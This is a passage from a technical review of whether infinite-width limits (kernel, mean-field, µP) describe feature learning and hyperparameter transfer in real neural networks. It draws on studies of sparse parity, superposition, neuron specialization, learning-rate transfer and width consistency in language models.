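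The expansion is a good argument against using the kernel limit for deep networks. But it does not show that feature learning needs finite width, because under µP the hidden layers change even in the infinite-width limit. The expansion also describes small departures from the untrained network. In the Word2Vec experiment, training arranged initially random word vectors into separate groups of cities and states, a change that is hard to describe as a correction of a few per cent.

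### An abrupt alignment at 512 neurons

The Bayesian theory by Göring, Nam and colleagues deals with larger changes. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons on sparse parity. Each input is a list of 35 numbers, each 1 or −1. The right answer is the product of four of them, but the network has to learn which four. Any three of the four give no information about the answer, so the network can't learn them one at a time.

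In the exact Bayesian posterior, every neuron interacts with every other. Göring and colleagues replace these interactions with their average, which gives a self-consistent equation like the one for ρ. They call this a mean-field theory, although n stays finite and the output factor is 1/√n.

In this theory, the prior keeps each neuron's weights small and equally likely to point in any direction, while the data favour weights that agree with the target. The theory multiplies the data's influence by 1/(κ²√n), where n is the number of neurons and κ measures the noise added in training. For κ = 0.05, this multiplier is about 18 at n = 512 and 0.4 at n = 1,000,000. As n goes to infinity, it vanishes and the theory reduces to kernel regression. At n = 512, the data outweigh the prior once there are enough examples or the noise is low enough. The network's alignment with the target stays at zero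 until that point and then jumps, whereas in the kernel limit it rises smoothly.

The theory predicted roughly when this alignment begins, but it greatly underestimated how much the test error improves afterwards. In the trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons became strongly correlated with the target. Göring and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which neurons that happen to start better aligned get larger updates, which align them further. As these few neurons reduce the error, the others receive a weaker signal and weight decay dominates their updates. The averaged theory misses this effect because it pushes all neurons to align in the same way.

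They then gave the weights on each input coordinate their own penalty. The penalty is roughly one divided by the average squared weight on that coordinate, so it is lower for inputs the network already uses. With this addition, the theory matched the measured test errors across a range of dataset sizes and noise levels. They also calculated how much noise the network can tolerate before alignment disappears, assuming unlimited data and a slight initial preference for the relevant inputs. For d inputs, of which k are relevant, the critical value of κ² is, apart from constants, 1/√(dk) in the plain theory and 1/√k in the extended one. With 35 inputs, the second value is about six times larger.

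The extended theory's success somewhat weakens the case for finite size, because the theory still treats neurons as independent given the averages and so does not need direct interactions between particular neurons. Whether features disappear at infinite width also depends on the scaling. Vaintrob and Hänni use an output factor of 1/n and weight the data in proportion to n, so the data continue to shape the neurons at any width. Göring and colleagues caution that their extension may work best for tasks in which few inputs matter.

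### When the data grow with the network

Simon and colleagues point out that limits that keep the dataset fixed while the width grows cannot show how the loss depends on model size. Suppose we train wider and wider networks on 50,000 images. Once the networks are wide enough to fit every image, the test loss approaches a final value, and the limit gives only that value. A developer choosing between two models needs the loss at each of their widths.

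Developers who train on 20 tokens per parameter need about 100 times as much text for a network ten times as wide, because its hidden matrices have about 100 times as many weights. The number of tokens per neuron therefore rises tenfold, whereas in an infinite-width limit with fixed data it falls to zero. This mismatch is an objection to µP as much as to the kernel limit.

In a joint limit, the amount of data and the width go to infinity at a fixed ratio. In *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) used such a limit to study how a network reuses what it learned on one task for another. They trained two-layer Bayesian networks on 800 images from a source task and 100 from a related target task. An adjustable penalty pulled the target network's first-layer weights towards the source network's.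 The theory agreed well with simulations at widths of 500 and 1,000. It also predicted that transfer becomes almost useless in very wide networks. At a width of ten times the number of source images, the best setting improved performance by less than 2 per cent over training from scratch. Narrower networks with the penalty did better than the infinitely wide one.

The infinitely wide network in this comparison is again a kernel machine, and Ingrosso and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is possible in infinite-width limits with feature learning. They expect their theory to fail when the number of examples is proportional to the number of parameters rather than neurons, as it is when developers train language models.

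Another joint limit makes predictions about features in the strong sense. In the work of Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, the neurons, examples and input coordinates all grow in proportion. The target depends on a few directions in the input, and the question is which directions the first layer picks up in its first two steps of gradient descent. The first step adds at most one. If the learning rates of the two steps grow as n^α₁ and n^α₂, the number of directions after the second step depends on

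α₂ / (½ − α₁), rounded down.

This gives four directions if both exponents are 0.4 and none if both are 0.2.

Reusing the first step's examples in the second step also lets the network find directions along which the target has no linear trend, whereas with fresh examples it finds only directions that have one. An example of a target without a linear trend is z³ − 3z, where z is the input's position along some direction and follows a bell curve. Reuse helps because the first step leaves a trace of each example's label in the weights, which affects the network's response when it sees that example again. With far more examples than input coordinates, each example's share of the update would be too small to matter. A mean-field equation that averages over unlimited fresh data therefore omits an effect that helps determine which features the network learns. However, Moniri and Hassani's analysis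 covers only two steps and keeps the outgoing weights fixed.

### More features than neurons

An infinitely wide network never runs short of neurons, but a real network may. It can then use superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

Suppose a single neuron has to store two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It computes h = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer estimates the two numbers as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The outputs are correctly 1 and 0 if only x₁ is 1, and 0 and 1 if only x₂ is 1. The scheme fails only if both are 1, because they cancel and both outputs are 0. If each number is 1 in one per cent of inputs, independently of the other, the scheme fails on average once in 10,000 inputs.

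Without the ReLU, the outputs would be h and −h, and an x₁ of 1 would produce a false −1 in the output for x₂. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this interference. Because of interference, a linear model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. A ReLU makes negative interference harmless as long as only one feature is present.

If the task stays fixed, interference disappears as the width grows. Two random directions in a layer of n neurons overlap by about 1/√n. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, 100 features that are present at once disturb another feature by about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. With a million neurons, the disturbance falls to about 0.01. Interference between random directions would persist in the limit only if the number of features present at once grew in proportion to n. The mean-field and µP limits keep the task fixed, so they cannot describe superposition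 that results from having too few neurons.

Little work studies superposition in wide-network limits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, covers how many features a layer can hold and how superposition relates to the way loss falls with model size. *A tale of three theories*, an informal and preliminary write-up, applies mean-field methods to sparse denoising, in which a network must recover a few real signals from a noisy input. Vaintrob and Greenspan say this fits a small extension of mean-field theory.

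### Circuits that rest on a few neurons

Every infinite-width limit relies on averages over many neurons, and this fails if only a few neurons compute the learned function. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate when this specialization occurs in Bayesian networks with standard scaling. Their main example is a target of the form z³ − 3z, where z depends on a single direction in an input with d coordinates. For each possible solution, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that a random network contains it. The number of examples needed to learn the target is proportional to the smallest of these values.

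Suppose that M neurons in a two-layer network align with the relevant direction. Each alignment costs about d, because a random vector with d coordinates rarely points the right way. The outgoing weights of these M neurons must then produce the whole output. They start at a size of only 1/√n and have to grow to about 1/M, which costs about n/M in total. Apart from constants, the cost of the solution is

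M · d + n/M

This quantity is lowest when M = √(n/d). For d = 100 and n = 10,000, ten neurons specialize and its value is 2,000. With either one specialized neuron or 100, the value is 10,100. For the kernel solution, in which no neuron specializes, it is d³, or one million.

In a network with a million neurons, the best M is 100. That is ten times as many specialized neurons as in a network with 10,000, but their share of the layer has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. They therefore disappear from the distribution of neurons as n grows, although the network's output still depends on them. The kernel solution becomes the better one only when n exceeds roughly d⁵, or ten billion here. When Rubin and colleagues widened a network while keeping the data fixed, the number of specialized neurons did grow in proportion to √(n/d). But for a ReLU network learning parity, they found that the number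 stays finite.

With two hidden layers, of widths n₁ and n₂, the widths can determine which layer contains the feature. In one solution, some first-layer neurons align with the relevant direction and all second-layer neurons pick up a little of the target, with a penalty of about (n₁n₂d)^(1/3). In the other, the first layer stays random and some second-layer neurons align with the direction, with a penalty of about √(n₂d). For d = 100 and n₂ = 10,000, the first solution has the lower penalty when n₁ is below about 1,000, and the second does above that. In experiments, the number of specialized first-layer neurons rose with that layer's width as predicted, until second-layer neurons specialized instead.

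This is better evidence for the finite-size view than a small correction would be, because the same task leads to a different internal solution when the width changes. However, the estimates are heuristic and assume a scaling with a kernel limit. Rubin and colleagues warn that their bound on the number of examples can become uninformative under mean-field scaling. They also leave open what happens when several features interact, as in superposition.

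### Could each circuit have its own limit?

Defenders of the mean-field limit reply to the argument from scarcity by suggesting that a large network consists of many small circuits, each with a task so simple that the network's width is practically infinite for it. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so the circuits share a limited total weight size, and each is under more pressure to use small weights than it would be alone. This pressure acts much like changing the output factor from 1/√n to 1/n, so each circuit might behave as if in its own mean-field limit, even in a network with standard scaling.

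A rough calculation shows how crowding could have such an effect. With 10,000 neurons and the factor 1/√n, learning one task shifts each neuron by about 0.01. If the network learns 10,000 unrelated tasks that each shift the neurons in a different direction, the total shift is about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The neurons then differ visibly from random ones, although any single task would leave them almost unchanged.

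Only the part of the reply about a single task has a proof. Vaintrob and Hänni consider targets that depend on d inputs, each 1 or −1, and networks of fixed depth with the output factor 1/n. They call a quantity polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of d. They prove that an infinitely wide Bayesian network can learn a target from a polynomial number of examples exactly when a network of polynomial width can. The targets that both can learn this way are exactly those that some network of polynomial width can compute with a small error. The kernel limit lacks this property because small networks can compute parities that kernel methods need far more examples to learn.

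The proof converts networks from one width to another. To widen a network, it replaces each neuron with many slightly noisy copies. To shrink an infinitely wide one, it samples a limited number of neurons, keeps their response in the few directions that the data determine, and fills in the rest with fresh random noise. The small network gives nearly the same output as the infinite one on every input.

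So for Bayesian networks of this kind, infinitely wide networks can still learn any target that a network of moderate size could learn. This is a strong objection to the claim that useful feature learning requires finite size. But the theorem does not show that training would produce the sampled network, so a finite network could learn the same function with different features. Vaintrob and Hänni also do not claim that their constants are practical, and the powers of d depend on the depth.

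The claims about many circuits are conjecture. Nobody has shown in general that large networks divide into small circuits, that competition for weight size affects each circuit as described, or that each then follows a mean-field limit. The sparse denoising example is preliminary. Small trained networks and an infinite-width theory give the same mechanism for modular addition, but this is a single task and so does not test what happens when circuits compete.

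The reply also does not cover circuits that depend on a single, unduplicated neuron. In a network of n = 10,000 ReLU neurons with the factor 1/n, one neuron can produce an output of 1 if its incoming and outgoing weights both grow to about 100. The sum of their squares, which determines how improbable they are under the prior, is then 20,000. Moving all 10,000 neurons by about 1 each gives a similar sum, and both sums grow in proportion to n, so a circuit that relies on one neuron can remain competitive at any width. If the activation function cannot exceed 1, the outgoing weight alone has to reach 10,000, and its square is 100 million. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem assumes a bounded activation function, which makes single-neuron circuits far too improbable, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

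## Does hyperparameter transfer show that the limit is right?

Developers tune learning rates on small networks and reuse them on large ones, and under µP this often works. The theory of infinite networks led to this method, so its success is some evidence that real networks are close to the limit. The evidence would be stronger if settings transferred only under the conditions that the theory assumes, and only between networks scaled by µP. But they also transfer in other cases, and sometimes fail to transfer under µP.

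### What the derivation assumes

The derivation of µP lets the width grow while everything else stays fixed. Kalra and Barkeshli list three assumptions behind it that large training runs violate.

One assumption is that the number of training steps doesn't grow with the width and so becomes negligible beside it. In their own experiments, networks with widths of 128 to 2,048 trained for 10,000 steps. Small effects can add up over that many steps. If the theory neglects an effect of size 1/n per step, where n is the width, then in a network of width 1,000 the total is at most 0.1 after 100 steps but could reach 10 after 10,000.

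The dataset is also supposed to stay fixed as the network widens, but in practice it grows too. With 20 tokens per parameter and a fixed batch size, a network ten times as wide takes about 100 times as many steps, so its ratio of steps to width is ten times as high. Widening a network in this way takes it further from the limit's assumptions.

Finally, the derivation assumes that weight updates align fully with the activations they act on.

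The derivation also leaves out warmup, the common practice of gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training. Kalra and Barkeshli found that transfer under µP depends on warmup. When warmup took up 1 to 5 per cent of the training run, the loss was too erratic to extrapolate from one width to another. The loss was noticeably smoother at 10 per cent.

### Alignment is only partial

Alignment is the easiest of these assumptions to measure. A sum of n random products has a size of about n^0.5, and a fully aligned sum has a size of n^1, so the exponent measures alignment. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, tracked this exponent in transformers of width 4,096. It started at 0.5, as expected for random weights. With Adam, it never exceeded 0.8 in the feed-forward layers. In the output layer, it peaked above 0.9 under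 µP and between 0.7 and 0.8 under SP.

At this width, an exponent of 0.8 means the products add up to about 780. Random products would add up to 64 and fully aligned ones to 4,096, which is the figure µP assumes. The measurement uses the whole weight matrix, including what remains of the random initial weights, so it does not directly test µP's assumption, which is about the updates alone.

Everett and colleagues then trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters and found that settings transferred under all four parametrizations they tried. The best combination for Adam was SP with a separate learning rate for each type of layer, constant for the embedding and proportional to 1/n for the rest. This differs from µP only in its larger initial output weights.

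According to Yang and Hu, a network with such output weights cannot both stay stable and learn features at infinite width, because changes in the last hidden layer align with these weights and make the output diverge. Everett and colleagues reply that if this alignment stays low, SP with separate learning rates also has a limit in which features change. So even if transfer is evidence for some feature-learning limit, it isn't evidence for µP's limit in particular.

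### Sixteen steps between SP and µP

Kalra and Barkeshli asked which part of µP makes the learning rate transfer. To measure the quality of transfer, they fitted a formula to the final loss of many training runs. With ν as the logarithm of the learning rate, the formula is

L(ν; n) = L∞ + A · n^(−α) + ½C · n^γ · (ν − ν∞ − B · n^(−β))²

The first two terms give the best possible loss at width n. The last term is a parabola that gives the cost of missing the best learning rate, which itself approaches ν∞ as the network gets wider. They derive three measures from this fit:

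- The predictability error is the average squared difference between the measured losses and the formula. If it is large, nobody can extrapolate reliably.
- The robustness exponent is κ = α − 2β + γ. Using ν∞ at width n costs about n^(γ−2β), while the improvement still available from widening is about n^(−α), and κ is the exponent of their ratio. If κ is negative, the cost becomes negligible in wide networks.
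- The asymptotic gap is the amount by which the predicted loss at infinite width exceeds that of the best parametrization.

Kalra and Barkeshli's version of SP divides the learning rate of every layer by n. With AdamW, µP differs from it in four ways. It keeps the embedding's learning rate constant, and does the same for the normalization layers (LayerNorm), which rescale activations to a standard size. It initializes the output weights at a scale of 1/n instead of 1/√n, and it divides attention scores by the head size instead of its square root. Turning each change on or off gives 16 versions. Kalra and Barkeshli trained all of them at eight widths with 20 learning rates and eight weight-decay settings, once for a fixed number of steps and once with 20 tokens per parameter. The sweep took about 160,000 GPU hours.

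The table shows the fixed-step results for SP, µP and the eight versions that differ from one of them in a single respect.

| Version | Predictability error | κ | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| µP | 0.0034 | −2.64 | smooth loss curves |
| SP | about 3 times µP's | −3.51 | unstable near the best learning rate |
| SP + µP's embedding rate | matches µP | matches µP | smooth loss curves |
| µP + SP's embedding rate | high | – | unstable |
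| SP + µP's attention scaling | similar to SP | 0.51 | less stable at large widths |
| µP + SP's attention scaling | similar to SP | 0.88 | best learning rate falls with width |
| SP + µP's LayerNorm rate | about 10 times SP's | – | very unstable, but best predicted loss at infinite width |
| µP + SP's LayerNorm rate | slightly below µP's | – | slightly higher loss |
| SP + µP's output weights | similar to SP | similar to SP | almost no effect |
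| µP + SP's output weights | – | – | unstable at small widths only |

The remaining six versions combine two changes. The one that gives SP µP's embedding rate and attention scaling transferred reliably even without weight decay.

The embedding's learning rate accounts for nearly all of µP's advantage. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered it partway through a µP run, the loss ended 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and lowering it earlier increased the loss more. Raising it early in an SP run removed the instability. Convolutional networks have neither an embedding nor attention, but the first layer also mattered most in those trained on small photographs.

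This weakens the argument from transfer to the limit. The rule for the embedding can be derived without an infinite network, because it follows from the fact that a lookup doesn't sum over the width. The smaller output weights made hardly any difference, even though they are what takes µP out of the kernel limit in Yang and Hu's analysis. Everett and colleagues went up to a width of 16,384, and SP with separate learning rates still did better than µP. Their result weakens the possible objection that the range from 128 to 2,048, over which √n grows only fourfold, may be too narrow for the problem to show.

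Transfer was less robust in the runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which are closer to what developers do. As weight decay increased, κ rose to about zero for most versions, including µP. All these results come from single runs of transformers with up to about a billion parameters, trained on one dataset.

### Weight decay cancels the rule

µTransfer with AdamW works better if one raises the weight-decay setting λ whenever µP lowers the learning rate η. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, argue that this repair does more than patch a detail, because for most of the training run it undoes µP's rule for the hidden layers.

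Weight decay shrinks the weights until the shrinkage balances the growth that the updates cause. From then on, the size of an update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. If we make a network 16 times as wide, µP divides η by 16. With λ unchanged, the relative updates end up a quarter as large. Multiplying λ by 16 keeps ηλ, and therefore the relative updates, the same.

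Kosson and colleagues measured which of these the network needs. µP assumes that the same relative change in the weights changes a wider network's activations more, by a factor that grows as √n. In LLaMA-style language models, this held only briefly at the start of training, and then the factor fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, the activations change equally across widths only if the relative weight updates are equal. With the repair they were equal, and the best learning rate transferred. Without it, the wider network's activations changed much less, and the best learning rate did not transfer in long runs.

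They trace the broken assumption to the size of the batch, the set of examples used for one update. Each input in the batch adds its own term to the update. When the network processes one of these inputs again, that input's own term has its full effect, while each other term has a random effect smaller by a factor of √n. In their runs, a batch contained 1,048,576 tokens. If the inputs are unrelated and n = 2,048, the combined effect of the other terms is about √(1,048,576 / 2,048) ≈ 23 times that of the input's own term. In the infinite-width limit, where the batch size stays fixed, their combined effect is zero. Real inputs start out with similar gradients, which explains why µP's assumption holds at first.

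On this account, µP's rule for the hidden layers works as a kind of warmup. In the example, the relative updates start at one sixteenth of the size they would have without µP and gradually catch up. When Kosson and colleagues replaced the rule with an explicit exponential warmup, the learning rate could still transfer, though high learning rates were slightly less stable. A longer linear warmup did not achieve this. Convolutional networks trained on photographs did not need the extra warmup.

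Kalra and Barkeshli reply that weight decay alone did not fix their unstable versions. Both results could be right, because the two studies varied different things. Kalra and Barkeshli's SP lowers the embedding's learning rate along with every other layer's, while Kosson and colleagues left all learning rates unchanged in the runs where they removed µP's rule.

Kosson and colleagues' results support µP's aim, since hyperparameters transferred when activations changed equally at every width. But for most of training, a balance between updates and weight decay kept those changes equal, and the derivation of µP doesn't include this balance.

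### A fitted rule did better at scale

Some developers measure the best learning rate for several small models and fit a curve, instead of relying on a parametrization. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* compared this approach with µTransfer in January 2026, using mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

The researchers fitted their rule to models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. The best learning rate fell as N^(−0.22) with the number of parameters and as D^(−0.35) with the number of tokens. Ten times as many parameters lower it by 40 per cent and ten times as much data by 55 per cent, so a theory with fixed data leaves out a large effect. For µTransfer, they tuned a model with 2 billion parameters and included published corrections for depth, weight decay and the length of training.

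The fitted rule gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage of training on high-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.51 per cent on MMLU with the fitted rule and 42.23 per cent with µTransfer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.81 and 40.58 per cent.

Tuning separate learning rates for the embedding, the hidden layers, the output layer and the router (which assigns tokens to experts) brought no noticeable gain over a single one. The researchers attribute this to QK-Norm, a newer component that normalizes queries and keys before the model compares them. Under SP, attention scores grew with width without QK-Norm, as *Tensor Programs V* had reported, but stayed level with it, so a change in architecture can achieve part of what µP does.

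The differences in score are small, and the study leaves open whether they would also appear in models without experts. It gives more reason to doubt that µTransfer is the best available recipe than to doubt the limit. But if the transferred learning rate is somewhat wrong at scale, µTransfer's success cannot be strong evidence that the large network is near its limit.

### What theorists can prove

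Several theoretical results suggest that transfer under µP is not an accident. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proves that the best learning rate η for a linear network converges to a non-zero value as the width grows. After one step of gradient descent, the network's output is a polynomial in η. Under µP, every term except the one proportional to η vanishes at infinite width, so the loss becomes a parabola in η whose minimum is easy to calculate. For a single training example with coordinates of size 1, the best learning rate approaches 1/L, where L is the number of trained layers. At finite width n, the best rate differs from this limit by order 1/√n. Under SP, the best learning rate shrinks to zero as the width grows.

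The proof covers deep linear networks whose first and last layers stay frozen, trained with a squared loss on all the data at once. It also extends to later steps, but Kalra and Barkeshli note that it then assumes a single best learning rate and gives no convergence rate. The proof also assumes a fixed dataset and a fixed number of steps, two of the assumptions that large training runs violate.

*Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (Yaida, 2022) derives a range of scalings that runs from the kernel scaling to µP by requiring that signals neither explode nor vanish and that every layer contribute equally to learning. As Kalra and Barkeshli summarize the argument, the largest terms in the equation for the network's output do not depend on width under µP. This applies to nonlinear networks too. The smaller terms can still accumulate over a long training run and shift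 the best learning rate.

*Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) studied sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Gradient descent overshoots further with every step once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, so a sharpness of 20 allows learning rates of up to 0.1. Under µP, the sharpness rose or fell to nearly the same level at every width and then stayed there. But the training loss and the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel differed more and more between widths during training.

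Equal sharpness would explain how a learning rate can transfer between networks that have learned different functions, because it puts the same upper limit on their learning rates. And because the neural tangent kernel is computed partly from the hidden activations, its drift suggests that the features had not settled when the sharpness had. But the upper limit is not the same as the best learning rate, and how the two are connected remains unclear.

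### A stable part of the loss

Convergence of the loss does not guarantee that transfer is worthwhile. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, assume that the best loss at width n is about n^(−α) above its limit and that the best learning rate is about n^(−β) from its limit. Since the loss is roughly a parabola around its lowest point, reusing the small network's learning rate raises the large network's loss by about n^(−2β). They call transfer fast if this increase shrinks faster than the gap in the loss, which requires 2β > α, and prove that tuning a small network then makes better use of computing power than tuning the large one directly. The existence of a limit guarantees only that 2β is at least α, and if the two are equal, transfer may be no better than direct tuning.

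Some networks do no better than this guarantee even under µP. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to decide whether an input with 64 coordinates lies outside a certain ball. The best learning rate kept drifting as the width grew, and the fitted exponents gave 2β ≈ α. On another artificial task, the best learning rate barely moved at smaller widths and then jumped at a width of 8,192. Tuning only at smaller widths would have suggested perfect transfer and given the wrong learning rate for the wider network.

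The learning rate transferred much better in language models. In small LLaMA-type transformers trained with Adam, the best learning rate at width 128 was practically optimal at width 2,048, although the loss was still approaching its limit slowly, at a rate of about 1/√n. To explain this, Ghosh and colleagues found the 60 directions in which each update to a weight matrix lowered the loss most, and added up their contributions. These directions produced most of the improvement in the loss, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training, but their contribution hardly depended on the learning rate.

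A simplified loss shows why the learning rate transfers in this situation:

L = (ν − 3)² + 10/√n

The best ν is 3 at every width, whatever the second term stands for, even if it contains everything that a wide network learns and a narrow one doesn't.

In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the stable part of the improvement came mainly from easy examples and the width-dependent part from hard ones. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced Adam with Muon in the language models, the improvement was spread over more directions and the best learning rate shifted more with width, which is consistent with their explanation. They describe their evidence as qualitative, and used the network of width 2,048 in place of an infinite one.

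If this explanation is right, transfer shows that a few quantities governing stability and the early, easy part of learning converge at small widths. It does not show that the learned features have converged, because a wider network presumably gets the hard examples right by representing something the narrower one lacks. Seo and colleagues' hybrid models fit this reading, since their learning rates transferred even though the size of their activations still changed with width.

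### An experiment that measures features too

Researchers would have to vary the width and check both the learning rate and the features in the same networks to separate the two claims. They could plant two artificial patterns in the training text, such as made-up words that determine what comes later in the sentence. One pattern would appear in one in a hundred sentences and the other in one in a million. They would then train models under µP at widths from 256 to 8,192, with several random initializations at each width and the same text in the same order.

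The researchers would record the best learning rate and the sharpness at each width. They would also test whether the hidden layers represent each pattern by altering the relevant activations and checking whether the model's predictions change. If the best learning rate is the same from width 256 onwards but the hidden layers represent the rare pattern only at width 4,096, then the learning rate transferred before the features had converged. If both settle at the same width, and still do when the researchers change the patterns and their frequencies, then successful transfer would be evidence about features.

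The researchers could use the same models to test features that nobody planted. For a fixed set of sentences, they could compare the similarity matrices of hidden activations between a narrow and a wide network, then between two wide networks with different initial weights. The features have converged by the narrow network's width only if the first difference is no larger than the second.

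## Do networks of practical width behave like the limit?

A learning rate can transfer between widths even while the learned features still change with width, so a direct test requires training the same network at several widths and comparing what each one learns. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, did this under µP for image and language networks. They used their widest network to approximate the limit, since an infinitely wide network can't be trained. They also checked that the difference between successive widths kept shrinking as width increased.

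### From loss curves to attention patterns

In the main experiments the networks saw each example only once or a few times, so memorization had little effect. The table shows roughly how wide a network had to be before its loss curve stopped depending on width. The image networks were convolutional, so their width is the number of filters per layer.

| Data | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
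| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | four passes, with altered copies of the images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | one pass | about 4,000 |

All of these are practical widths. The largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288.

Two networks can have the same loss and still make different mistakes, so Vyas and colleagues tracked individual predictions, such as a network's score for the correct label of one test image. Throughout training, wider networks had scores closer to those of the widest network.

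The hidden layers were also similar across large widths. Before training, the hidden values of the image networks followed a bell curve. Training on CIFAR-5m shifted and distorted the curve, and the resulting shape was nearly the same at every large width. The feature kernels, which measure how similarly a layer responds to each pair of inputs, also converged, as did the attention patterns of the transformers. DMFT predicts these quantities for an infinitely wide network. Networks in the kernel scaling, which also has an infinite-width limit, did not show this consistency.

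On CIFAR-5m, the agreement lasted for the whole training run. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, and for GPT-2 models trained on web text, narrow networks eventually left the common loss curve and did worse, while wider networks stayed on it for longer. The width a network needs to match the limit therefore grows with training time.

Vyas and colleagues warn that their conclusion holds only for a fixed training time. Developers train wider networks for longer, and longer training increases the width a network needs to behave like the limit. These experiments do not show whether the width needed grows faster than the width developers use.

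### Scatter between seeds and a shared error

Narrow networks deviate from the limit in two ways. The first is that networks that start from different random weights (different seeds) learn slightly different functions. The variance of their outputs falls as 1/n, where n is the width, so a network four times as wide has a quarter of the variance and typically deviates half as far from the average.

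Ensembling, which means averaging the outputs of many networks, removes this scatter. Suppose an infinitely wide network would give the correct answer a score of 5, and three narrow networks give it 4.1, 4.4 and 4.7. Their average is 4.4, and adding more narrow networks would make the average more precise without bringing it closer to 5. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining 0.6 the bias of narrow width.

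In their experiments, the bias of narrow networks was much larger than the variance, and it was larger on harder tasks. A single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones. So the narrow networks differed from the wide one by a shared error as well as by random noise.

To find the source of the bias, the team studied a simple network in the lazy regime, where a fixed kernel describes training. Such training fits some patterns in the data quickly and others slowly. The speeds hardly depended on width, but the slow patterns made up more of the task in narrower networks. Kernels computed from the trained CIFAR-5m networks showed the same difference.

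For ImageNet and Wikitext-103, a simple formula fitted the training loss late in training very well:

L(n) = D + C · n^(−β)

Here D is the loss at infinite width. The fit matters because shrinking differences between successive widths do not prove that a limit exists. For example, the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound although its terms shrink to zero. A power law with β clearly above zero, however, levels off.

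The measured values of the exponent β differed significantly from 1 and depended on the task. If the deviation were a small correction to the mean-field limit, β would be 1 for every task, and doubling the width would halve the distance to the limit. So late in training, a limit seems to exist, but adding the first finite-width correction to it does not describe the networks people use.

### Cases where narrower is better

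The results differed when networks trained on the same data many times. On a subset of 200,000 images, their training losses had not converged even at the largest widths, although both the bias and the variance in their test errors shrank towards zero. When Vyas and colleagues used 50,000 images and gave half of them noisy labels, some ensembles of narrow networks did better than ensembles of wide ones.

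*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) studies continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. It compares fully connected networks of different widths with a simulated infinite-width limit, while varying γ₀, the strength of feature learning. Wider networks forgot less when γ₀ was below a certain value, but above that value they forgot more, and the infinitely wide network forgot most.

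Finite size brought a benefit in both results, but this may not be enough to contradict the Discretization Hypothesis as Simon and colleagues read it. They asked for a general benefit that only finite size can provide. Stopping training earlier might also keep a wide network from memorizing wrong labels, and a smaller γ₀ might reduce forgetting at any width.

### Language models

Later work on language models agrees with the Wikitext-103 result. In the models of Ghosh and colleagues, the extra improvement in loss from greater width also came mainly late in training. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) followed LLaMA-style models of width 512 and 1,024 through 9 billion tokens and estimated how often gradients from training text and test text were misaligned. Misalignment was rarer in the wider model at all five checkpoints, so more training did not remove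 the difference. But these studies measured losses and gradients, and the hidden layers of models of different widths could agree more or less closely than those measurements suggest.

Comparing seeds gives another estimate of the distance to the limit. With gradient descent, all seeds agree in the µP limit, so disagreement between them is a finite-size effect. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured this disagreement by comparing the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token. Their models had 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds per size.

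The disagreement did not simply shrink during training:

- Until about step 16, all models gave every token nearly the same probability.
- By step 256 they had learned how common each token is, and they agreed closely.
- By step 2,000 they had begun to use the context, each in a different way, and the agreement fell sharply.
- After that, the larger models slowly became more alike. The smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started.

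The loss fell throughout, so for a while the models improved while becoming less alike. By the end, their predictions agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens their predictions differed more than before training, when they were all guesses.

This is consistent with a variance that falls with model size, although the larger models were deeper as well as wider and did not use µP. It also suggests that a single model can be close to the limit in its use of common words and far from it in its use of rare ones.

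### Agreement between different kinds of network

Some researchers expect convergence to go much further. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if one model processes images and the other text. If that were true, width would be one of many details that do not affect what a large network learns.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models learn similar representations of numbers, with components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. These components grew smoothly during pretraining. Small transformers trained only on addition found a general solution for nine-digit numbers, but not reliably for three-digit numbers, each of which was a single token. In the three-digit case, a network trained with AdamW generalized from one seed and failed from another. Apparently, a structure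 emerges in every network only if the task forces it.

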